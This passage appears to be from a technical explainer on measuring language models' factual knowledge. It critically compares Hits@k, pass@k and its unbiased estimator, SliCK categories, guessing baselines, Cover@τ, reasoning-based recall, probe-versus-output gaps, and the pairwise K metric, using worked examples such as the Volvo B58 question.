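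A token can also rank high and still have a tiny probability. The 100th token's probability is at most 1 percent, because the 99 above it are at least as likely, and it is usually much lower. Wu and colleagues, who ranked each right answer among 100 options, also tried a measure called Accuracy@K, in which K is a confidence threshold rather than a rank. It reports accuracy only on the questions where the model's confidence in its chosen option reaches K, so a barely probable answer earns no credit when the threshold is high.

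### Blocking "unsure"

Tao and colleagues also tried to get models to write out the hidden answers. They argue that prompts that let a model answer "unsure" can suppress correct answers it would otherwise have given. Sun and colleagues had used such a prompt, which asked for short answers and included two examples, one of them answered "unsure".

Sun and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect can be. The original LLaMA with 33 billion parameters answered 19.0 percent of the DBpedia questions correctly, while the newer Llama 2 with 70 billion answered only 7.5 percent correctly. The larger model is unlikely to have known so much less. It gave no answer to about 68 percent of the questions, compared with 2 percent for LLaMA. The two models were also trained differently, so answering "unsure" may not explain the whole difference.

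Tao and colleagues' method, SkipUnsure, needs no retraining. It blocks "unsure" and other uninformative replies, so the model has to write something else. The table gives accuracy on DBpedia, in percent, before and after applying SkipUnsure, for five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 16.0 → 18.3 | 12.3 → 14.0 | 8.1 → 9.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8 → 13.6 | 7.3 → 10.5 | 5.1 → 7.6 |
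| Llama-3-70B | 11.2 → 23.0 | 8.7 → 18.1 | 6.0 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 → 15.6 | 5.3 → 10.1 | 3.7 → 7.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 17.3 → 20.1 | 12.1 → 14.3 | 9.0 → 10.2 |

This is the paper's best evidence of hidden knowledge, because it depends on complete answers rather than shared letters. Llama-3-70B did worse than Llama-2-70B on the head before the change and better after it, so "unsure" had been hiding some of what the newer model could do. The gains on IMDb were mostly smaller. Llama-3-70B rose from 19.1 to 25.4 percent on the head, while Llama-2-70B stayed at 25.2.

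But the gains are far too small to confirm the Hits@k scores. On DBpedia's head, Llama-3-70B gained 11.8 points, while the gap between its original accuracy and its Hits@100 was 80.9 points. SkipUnsure closed about 15 percent of the gap for Llama-3-70B and about 5 percent for Llama-3-8B. Some of the rest may still be real knowledge, since blocking "unsure" doesn't help when a model ranks a wrong answer above the right one. But a model that has to answer will sometimes guess correctly, so some of the 11.8 points may not come from stored facts.

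Sun and colleagues found that explicitly offering "unsure" greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, so blocking that response should bring many of them back. Accuracy doesn't show this drawback because it counts only correct answers. Even after its improvement, Llama-3-70B failed to answer 77 percent of the head questions correctly.

### Popular and obscure subjects

Tao and colleagues report that how well models express what they have stored depends strongly on a subject's popularity. This fits the idea that their test measures knowledge, because training data has more text about popular subjects. They also note that SkipUnsure helps most on popular subjects, and infer that models have stored more about those subjects.

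In relative terms, though, the gains varied little with popularity. The accuracy of both Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B roughly doubled on the head, torso and tail. The same pattern would appear if a model failed to give half of its right answers in every group. The larger absolute gain on the head is consistent with models knowing more about popular subjects, which was already clear from their ordinary accuracy, but it does not mean that a larger share of that knowledge is hidden.

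Popularity could also affect Hits@k through the matching rule. Where Sun and colleagues had no data on views or votes, as seems to be the case for DBpedia, they measured an entity's popularity by something like the number of facts recorded about it. Entities with many recorded facts may also have longer lists of valid answers, which are easier to match by accident.

### What a stricter measure would need

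A stricter measure would have to cover the whole answer. Cavicchini, Giunchiglia and Staiano (2026), in *KoRe*, use a version of this kind to test a method for giving models facts from a database. They require the exact tokens of the answer and find the rank of each one at its place in the sequence. The answer's rank is the worst of these:

rank of answer = largest rank among its tokens

If the three tokens of "souvenir" ranked 40th, 2nd and 1st, the word would count at k = 40 but not at k = 10. "Director" would get no credit for "Visual effects".

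With this rule, an unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 3.8 percent at k = 1, 15.6 percent at k = 5 and 22.3 percent at k = 10 on Tri-REx, a set of sentences about Wikidata facts. Tao and colleagues used different data and models, so we can't tell from these lower scores how much the three-character rule inflated theirs.

They also compared scores for Qwen3-8B on a set of simple factual questions with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. When the prompt includes the facts, the model certainly has access to the answer. The figures are percentages.

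| Prompt | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 23.3 |
| Question and facts | 6.2 | 46.7 | 65.6 | 82.5 |

Even when given the facts, the model scored only 6.2 percent at k = 1. Cavicchini and colleagues suggest that it often began with a conversational phrase, which lowered the rank of the answer's first token. This supports Tao and colleagues' basic idea, because the top token alone can badly understate what a model has available. However, part of a rise in score from k = 1 to k = 5 may also come from how a model starts its sentences rather than from difficulty in recalling facts.

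Requiring exact token matches would remove most accidental matches, but a model would still get credit for knowing the right type of answer. Researchers could measure that credit by swapping the gold answers among questions from the same template, leaving out any swaps that are correct, and calculating Hits@k again. *Head-to-Tail* would make this easy, because it has about 23 DBpedia questions for each template. If the right answers matched 90 percent of the time and the swapped ones 80 percent (invented figures), most of the original score would not depend on the particular facts. A 20 percent match rate for the swapped answers would make the case for hidden knowledge much stronger.

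A swap test gives one figure for a whole set of questions. Deciding whether a model knows a particular fact requires plausible wrong answers to that question, and Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as ranking correct answers above wrong ones. They apply this to every correct form of an answer, so a model that knows where something happened should rank both "NYC" and "New York City" above any wrong city. Hits@k counts the fact as known if a single token matching either name is among the top k.

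## Repeated sampling: known if the model ever says it

A complete answer is stronger evidence of knowledge than a high-ranking token, because the model has to produce every part of it. Some researchers therefore sample many answers to the same question and count the fact as known if any of them is correct. Their usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

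pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When asked who makes the Volvo B58, Gemma gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. If only that answer counts as correct, pass@k is 1.2 percent at k = 1 and 70 percent at k = 100.

The measure became common through research on computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, on 164 programming problems. A version called Codex-S solved 37.7 percent of them with one sample per problem, and wrote at least one working program for 77.5 percent with 100 samples. When the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was chosen from the 100, it solved the problem only 44.5 percent of the time. Programmers can find the working program by running tests, but facts have no such tests. A high pass@100 therefore shows that a model can produce the right answer, but not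 that it can distinguish that answer from the wrong ones it also produces.

### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then work out how often a random choice of k of these answers would include a correct one. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(n, k) possible choices, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is therefore

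1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

On average, this equals the true pass@k. Any particular set of k answers is entirely wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of all such sets that are entirely wrong, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, even though the sets overlap. Chen and colleagues proved this by averaging over the possible values of c:

Σ [C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)] × C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c)
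= (1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − k − c)
= (1 − p)^k

The second sum adds up the probabilities of every possible number of correct answers among n − k samples, so it equals 1.

Replacing p with c/n in the first formula is simpler, but the results are too low on average. If p is 0.1 and n and k are both 10, the true pass@k is 65 percent, but this method gives 49 percent on average.

Now suppose that 5 of 1,000 sampled answers are correct. A random choice of 100 misses all five only if they are all among the 900 answers left out, which has a probability of

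(900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) = 0.59

The estimate of pass@100 is therefore 41 percent. The table gives the estimate for other values of k.

| k | Estimated pass@k (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 22.7 |
| 100 | 41.0 |
| 130 | 50.2 |
| 500 | 96.9 |

The formula doesn't determine which k to use. A single sample will almost certainly be wrong, but from k = 130, at least one correct answer is more likely than not. With a large enough k, nearly every fact would count as known, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. A judgment that a fact is unknown is also uncertain, since an answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

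Results also depend on the sampling temperature. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of many has to be right.

Each different wrong answer the model produces also raises the risk that the grader gives credit by mistake, just as it raises the risk of an accidental match in Hits@k. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that drawing more samples cannot lower the rate at which an imperfect checker accepts wrong answers.

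### Four degrees of knowledge

Researchers can also grade facts by how readily the model produces them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) graded facts this way with SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question using ten different prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of the same type of question. For every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

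| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all correct | any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | some correct | any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | none correct | at least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
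| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of Wikidata facts rewritten as questions. A test using only greedy decoding would miss the weakly known facts under all ten prompts, so these facts matter most for hidden knowledge.

Whether a fact counts as weakly known or unknown depends partly on luck. If greedy decoding never gives the right answer and each sample has a 0.5 percent chance of being correct, the fact has a 55 percent chance of counting as weakly known rather than unknown.

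To see whether the categories predict behaviour, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts from one category at a time and tested it on other facts. They stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest. The table gives percent accuracy on the test facts.

| Fine-tuned on | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
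| Maybe known facts | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Weakly known facts | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown facts | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |

Accuracy follows the order of the categories in every row. That is expected for highly known facts, which the model had already answered correctly under all ten prompts. The last two columns are more useful to compare, because greedy decoding had failed on both groups. The model later got weakly known facts right at least ten times as often as unknown ones, so a single correct sample is informative, though not necessarily about that particular fact. "Journalist" is a common profession, and a model that guesses common professions could produce it by chance both before and after fine-tuning.

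The categories also predict what happens when a model trains on the facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When it trained until it had learned all the unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test facts fell to 55.8 percent, compared with 98.4 percent after equally long training on highly known facts. Accuracy also fell on question types that were not in the training data. Guessing common answers does not easily explain this, so it is better evidence that the scheme separates facts the model has stored from those it hasn't.

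The team also tried identifying unknown facts with P(True), the probability the model gives to an answer being correct. When both methods labeled the same share of facts as unknown, the model later answered more of the facts labeled by P(True) correctly, so sampling seemed to identify unknown facts better. But this comparison favours sampling, because it judges both methods by the answers the model writes. If a model can recognise a right answer but never produces it, sampling labels the fact unknown, the model's later answers are still wrong, and the comparison counts the label as correct. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and they tested only one model.

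Other papers have reused the scheme. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reduces it to three categories, for facts a model gets right always, sometimes or never. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses 20 prompts and classes 46.6 percent of its facts as highly known, 32.4 percent as maybe known, 5.3 percent as weakly known and 15.8 percent as unknown. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on highly known facts and by more on maybe known facts. Training only on highly known facts seemed to make weakly known facts even harder to recall.

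### Guessing from a list of common answers

A model that guesses enough times will sometimes be right. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solves 0.27 percent of the competition mathematics problems in the MATH dataset with one attempt at each, and 57 percent with 10,000. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Keep Guessing?* that many of these successes were lucky, because the answers are often small whole numbers.

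They therefore compared models with a fixed list of guesses, made up of the k most common answers in the dataset's training questions. The list is the same for every problem. On 128 MATH problems, a list of 1,000 guesses contained the right answer 73 percent of the time, while 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct contained it 97 percent of the time. The researchers express the difference as a share of what the list leaves unsolved:

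normalised coverage = (model's pass@k − list's pass@k) ÷ (1 − list's pass@k)

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct this is 0.24 ÷ 0.27, or 0.89. All the Pythia models scored below zero, meaning they did worse than the list. The researchers also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model reached the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine.

On 128 questions from EntityQuestions, the list beat all four Gemini and Gemma models once k was large enough. It did better than Gemini Flash on the two types of question with the fewest different answers in the training set, and worse on the two with the most. The training set has only 52 different answers for the position an athlete plays, but 9,608 for the name of somebody's child.

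Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a list has an advantage because its 1,000 guesses are all different, while 1,000 samples from a model usually contain far fewer different answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer 900 times, at most 100 of its samples can be right. When the list scores higher than a model, the result shows that pass@k at large k can give credit for facts that somebody could guess without knowing anything about the subject. It doesn't show that the model knows less than someone guessing from the list. A fairer test would limit the list to the number of different answers the model gave.

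The researchers also took 10 answers from the model and the other 990 from the list. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, this mixture scored 91 percent, close to the 97 percent for 1,000 samples from the model. The researchers suggest that models either "know" an answer or can do little better than informed guessing. That is probably too simple, because the remaining six points come from problems that the model solved only with many attempts and that the list did not cover. On EntityQuestions, however, the mixture did better than the model's own samples.

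### Ways to limit lucky guesses

One remedy is to ask only questions with many possible answers. Gekhman and others did this in later work, keeping four of the 24 relations in EntityQuestions: who makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and whom somebody married. They left out professions because a model can guess a common one. Some of the remaining answers are still easy to guess because the product's name contains the maker's name, as also happened in LAMA.

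Another remedy is to require a minimum frequency. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the model's samples are correct:

Cover@τ = problems with p of at least τ ÷ all problems

If one model solves every problem in half of its attempts, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. At τ = 0.4, the first model has a Cover@τ of 100 percent and the second has 50 percent. At τ = 0.8, the first model's score drops to zero and the second's stays at 50 percent.

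Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). The weights are equal at k = 1, but at k = 100 half of the total weight is on values of τ below 0.7 percent, so pass@100 mostly reflects whether a model ever succeeds. On one set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, an ordinary Qwen model reached a pass@k of 100 percent after 8,192 samples, although it solved few of the problems consistently.

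The choice of τ can change which model looks better. On mathematics problems unlike those in training, a model trained with GRPO and another trained with GSPO, both reinforcement learning methods, had almost equal accuracy with one sample, at 17.9 and 18.0 percent. The GRPO model solved 22.7 percent of the problems at least a fifth of the time, compared with 20.3 percent for the GSPO model. But the GSPO model solved 15.4 percent at least four fifths of the time, compared with 12.0 percent for the GRPO model.

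A minimum frequency removes some lucky guesses but may also remove the hidden knowledge researchers are looking for. An answer that appears 5 times in 1,000 samples fails a 1 percent threshold, even if it is an unusual name that the model could hardly have guessed. "Journalist" might appear in 5 percent of samples, and pass, for a person the model has never encountered. Comparing how often the model gives the same answer for other subjects would help. If "journalist" makes up 5 percent of the answers both for Scott McGrew and for everyone else, its frequency is no evidence that the model knows what he does.

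Other recent papers still use pass@k, but with caveats. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256, because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' factual knowledge to their training data, notes that pass@k doesn't account for how probability is spread over the answers.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimate what a model would say if researchers kept sampling. Their method, KnowSum, borrows from ecology, where the number of species seen only once or twice helps predict how many remain unseen. They asked models up to 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and checked each name against reference works. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the method predicted that it would name 1,189 in total if given 100 times as many additional queries.

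They conclude that models typically express only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge, but just 14 of their 36 estimates for theorems and diseases are in that range. The totals are also hard to accept as measures of stored knowledge. The method estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows 201 theorems, compared with 1,331 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Claude probably repeated the best-known theorems more often, in which case the method was measuring how varied its answers to one prompt were.

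### Letting a model reason first

All of these measures vary the number of attempts but not the way the model answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) varied how much the model writes before it answers. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, the model writes a reasoning trace before answering. Both modes use the same parameters, so any difference in the results must come from how the model uses what it has stored.

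The researchers used two sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA-Verified, which contains difficult factual questions, and the other had 250 questions from each of the four EntityQuestions relations above. They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode, without web search, and graded them with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at large k than at k = 1. For Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

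Reasoning usually helps by breaking a problem into steps, but 903 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. The researchers found no evidence that reasoning helped more with complex questions than with simple ones. They conclude that it mainly helped the models recall facts and let them reach some answers that were "effectively unreachable" without it.

For Qwen, part of the difference may come from the sampling settings. The researchers followed its developers' recommendations, which limit sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability with reasoning on, but 80 percent with reasoning off. Tokens outside that group can never appear, however many samples the researchers take. The settings for Gemini-2.5-Flash were the same in both modes.

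### One number for the whole curve

To summarise the effect of reasoning over all values of k, the team defined a measure called Ω. For each k, they calculated the percentage by which reasoning raised pass@k, then averaged these percentages with more weight on larger k:

Ω(N) = Σ k × [(pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) ÷ pass@k without] ÷ (1 + 2 + … + N)

Here the sum runs from k = 1 to N. Suppose, for example, that N is 3 and reasoning raises pass@k by 10 percent at k = 1, 20 percent at k = 2 and 30 percent at k = 3. Then Ω is (1 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 30) ÷ 6, or about 23 percent. In the study N was 100, so values of k above 50 received about three quarters of the weight and k = 1 received only 0.02 percent.

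Ω was highest for Qwen, the weakest of the three models, and higher on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions. The researchers suggest that weaker models have more hidden knowledge, which reasoning helps them express. However, Ω divides the gain by the score without reasoning, so the same gain in percentage points looks larger for a weaker model. A rise from 10 to 20 percent counts as a 100 percent improvement, and a rise from 60 to 70 percent as 17 percent. A higher Ω is therefore not enough to conclude that the weaker model had more facts left to recover.

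More varied answers could also raise pass@k. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) lists greater variety as one possible effect of reasoning, along with deriving the answer from other facts and recalling it directly. The traces in *Thinking to Recall* often included candidate answers, which may have made the final answers more varied. Variety matters most for questions that are easy to guess, such as those in SimpleQA-Verified that ask for a year.

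### Reasoning with the content removed

To find out why reasoning helped, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. The repeated phrase contains no facts, but the model still performs computations for every token of it. With one sample, accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

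The model might work better in reasoning mode, whatever the trace contains. The researchers tested this by including the phrase only once. The model did consistently better with the longer text than with the single phrase, so some of the gain came from the extra computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results improved only up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. It wrongly answered 2019 without reasoning, but correctly answered 2018 with either its own reasoning trace or the repeated phrase. In that trace, the model had only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not carry out.

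The content of the traces also helped. The researchers extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length, both when reasoning was off and when the facts replaced the trace. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning but answered correctly after seeing facts about the first nine. Some of the remaining facts mentioned the right answer in another context. Removing those too reduced the gain but did not eliminate it.

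The team attributes most of the benefit of reasoning to these related facts. That may be true at larger k, but it seems not to be true for a single sample. With its normal traces, the model scored 27.9 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions, after the researchers dropped a few questions from each set. The repeated phrase therefore produced roughly three quarters of the gain on the first set and more than four fifths on the second.

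Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 percent of answers were correct when every fact in the trace was correct, compared with 32.2 percent when at least one was false. Much of this difference comes from harder questions, which produce more errors in both the trace and the answer. The difference shrank but remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

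### How the compute allowed changes the gap

The prompt and later training also affect what a model can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) measured both effects in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in two closed-book tests, with one answer per question.

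| Setting | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 45.2 | 24.6 |
| Reasoning | 60.1 | 30.7 |
| Reasoning, with a prompt to think step by step | 61.2 | 32.0 |
| Reasoning, after reinforcement learning on TriviaQA | 70.0 | 34.9 |

The first three rows use the same parameters, so their differences cannot come from newly learned facts. The last row is harder to interpret, because training on TriviaQA questions could have taught the model which answers are common, as happened with trained prompts. The gain on Natural Questions, which was not used in training, suggests that the model also became better at recalling what it had stored.

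A model with the same parameters can therefore produce a fact in one setting but not in another. Suppose a probe finds the right answer to 60 percent of a set of questions, while the model's pass@100 is 40 percent without reasoning and 55 percent with it. The gap between the probe and pass@100 is then 20 points without reasoning and 5 points with it. *Inside-Out* reports answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. That result applies to the way the researchers sampled, and some of those answers might appear if a model could reason first.

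A probe may also benefit from the extra computation and recalled facts if it reads the hidden states after a reasoning trace. If the model reasons before answering but the probe reads hidden states produced without reasoning, hidden knowledge could seem to disappear, even if a probe applied after the reasoning would still outperform the model's answers.

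## Comparing internal and external knowledge on one scale

The gap between what a model encodes and what it writes is one score minus another, so it means little unless both scores measure the same thing. Published gaps often compare scores that measure different things. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1 percent. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2 percent. The researchers subtracted the detection rate from the AUC and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

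The detection rate ignores harmless cases and depends on how readily the model calls a case hazardous. AUC covers both hazardous and harmless cases and involves no threshold. If Qwen had called every case hazardous, it would have detected 100 percent of the hazards, and the same subtraction would suggest that it expressed more than it knew.

The study has enough data for fairer comparisons. Qwen also gave the right answer on 216 of the 256 harmless cases, or 84.4 percent. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the two rates. The table gives percentages, with gaps in percentage points.

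| Comparison | Qwen's answers | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate against AUC (as published) | 45.1 | 98.2 | 53 |
| AUC for both | 64.8 | 98.2 | 33 |
| Accuracy for both | 70.3 | 96.3 | 26 |

Even the smaller gaps are doubtful. A program classified Qwen's answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version raised the detection rate to 72.9 percent, which cut the published gap to 25 points.

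The probe may also have relied partly on differences in wording between the physician-written cases and the real patient messages. Of the 200 cases a physician wrote, 132 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the 200 real messages. A rule that called every physician-written case a hazard would have an AUC of about 83 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent, higher than Qwen's own. The probe's AUC was already about 96 percent at the earliest layer, as might be expected if it relied on wording.

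Basu and colleagues cite an older gap that has a similar problem. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported a 40 percent difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy for LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA. The best probe judged single answers true or false with 83.3 percent accuracy. The model's own answers were true 31.6 percent of the time, and it ranked a true answer first on 25.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions. Both figures are more than 50 points below the probe's accuracy, so neither matches the reported 40 percent difference.

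Judging one answer is clearly much easier than choosing among five. Random guessing gets about half of the single judgments right but only 22.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions. A typical question has one best true answer and about four false ones. If the probe's errors were independent, it would judge all five correctly only 40 percent of the time. Its multiple-choice score could be higher, because it could still rank the true answer first in some of the other cases. Li and colleagues also seem to have split their data by answer rather than by question, so the probe may have trained on paraphrases of the answers in its test.

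### Ranking every pair of answers

Gekhman and colleagues avoid such comparisons in *Inside-Out* by applying one procedure to every score. They start from a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris, and define four sets:

- Q contains every wording of the question, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the capital of France?"
- Ã contains every plausible answer, meaning every name for anything of the right type. Here that is every name for every city.
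- A contains every correct answer, such as "Paris" and "The city of Paris".
- Ω contains every pair of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "Paris" and "London".

A scoring function S uses the model to give each candidate answer a number. For one wording q, K is the share of pairs that S ranks the right way round:

K_q = number of pairs in Ω with S(q, correct answer) > S(q, wrong answer) ÷ number of pairs in Ω

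K = average of K_q over all wordings in Q

K* = 1 if K = 1, and 0 otherwise

K depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves K unchanged. Researchers can therefore use K to compare answer probabilities, which may be tiny, with probe outputs, which may be close to 0.5.

An external score uses only the model's output token probabilities, while an internal score may also use hidden states. An internal score T demonstrates hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

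average K using T > highest average K using any external score + Δ

If T is a probe, it must not have been trained on the test facts. The margin Δ excludes differences that could be due to chance, and Gekhman and colleagues set it with a significance test at the 5 percent level. With enough questions, even a small difference would pass this test. The definition applies to a set of facts, so a single question can illustrate hidden knowledge but not establish it.

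### The Volvo question, pair by pair

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate K with the Volvo B58 question. The table gives Gemma's scores for all six candidates, including the length-normalised probability.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
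| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The next table shows whether each score ranks the correct answer higher in each pair. "Volvo Buses" had the lowest probability of the six answers, so it ranks below even the others whose probabilities round to zero.

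| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | BMW | no | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | BMW Group | yes | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | BMW engines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo | Stellantis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW Group | no | no | tie | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW engines | no | no | yes | yes |
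| Volvo Buses | Stellantis | no | no | yes | yes |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Length normalisation lowers K because "BMW Group" is a longer answer than "Volvo". The figures are consistent with taking the cube root of the probability of "BMW Group" and the square root of the probability of "Volvo", which reverses their order. Only the probe has a K* of 1. Among the external scores, P(True) has the highest K, at 5/8, so the gap between internal and external knowledge on this question is 3/8.

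Combining the three external scores would not close the gap, because "BMW" scores higher than "Volvo" on all three and any weighted average would still rank the pair incorrectly. Improving the external result would require a new score, such as P(True) with a different prompt.

The example is weaker as evidence that Gemma knows who makes the bus. Both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which is also in the question, and none of the wrong answers do. A program that ranked answers sharing a word with the question above the others would also have a K of 1. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the full gold answer, but that rule does not exclude this one. They trained their probe on other questions about manufacturers, so it could have learned to score answers by shared words.

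The same question gives very different results under other definitions of knowledge:

| Definition | Result |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer is correct | no |
| Most probable candidate is correct | no |
| Correct answers' share of the listed probability | 1.6 percent |
| pass@100 | about 70 percent |
| Correct answers with P(True) above 0.5 | both |
| Correct answers with a probe score above 0.5 | neither |

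Greedy decoding must produce "BMW" because the answer has a total probability of 0.761, so each of its tokens has a probability of at least 0.761. The 1.6 percent is 0.012 divided by the total of 0.774.

The last two rows reverse the ranking result. At a threshold of 0.5, P(True) accepts both correct answers, while the probe rejects all six candidates even though it ranks them better. P(True) also wrongly accepts "BMW" and "BMW Group", so each score labels four candidates correctly. If researchers compared P(True)'s K of 62.5 percent with the zero percent of correct answers that the probe accepts, they would conclude that the model expresses far more knowledge than it encodes.

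### Why K compares answers to the same question

For a single question, K is the same as the AUC, except that AUC gives half credit for ties and K gives none. AUC's averaging over thresholds does not create a second difference, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest it can, because that average equals the share of correctly ranked pairs when ties count as half. The important difference arises when researchers pool answers from many questions before calculating the AUC.

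Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. For the first question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one answer is correct and all ten score 0. The pooled AUC is 0.9, even though the score cannot distinguish between answers to the same question. The AUC within each question is 0.5, and K is zero because every pair is a tie.

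*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits the pooled figure into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUC between questions

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example it is 18 percent. If N questions all have the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers, λ is 1/N, so with 1,000 questions only 0.1 percent of the pairs test what K measures. With only one answer per question, λ is zero, so no pair tests what K measures.

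Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They sampled 30 responses per question from nine models on four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems, and measured the model's confidence in each response in four ways. Within-Question Discrimination, their measure, takes pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and gives the share in which the correct response has the higher confidence. They compared it with calibration error, which is low when, for example, about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct.

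| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Within-Question Discrimination (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2 |
| Model writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0 |
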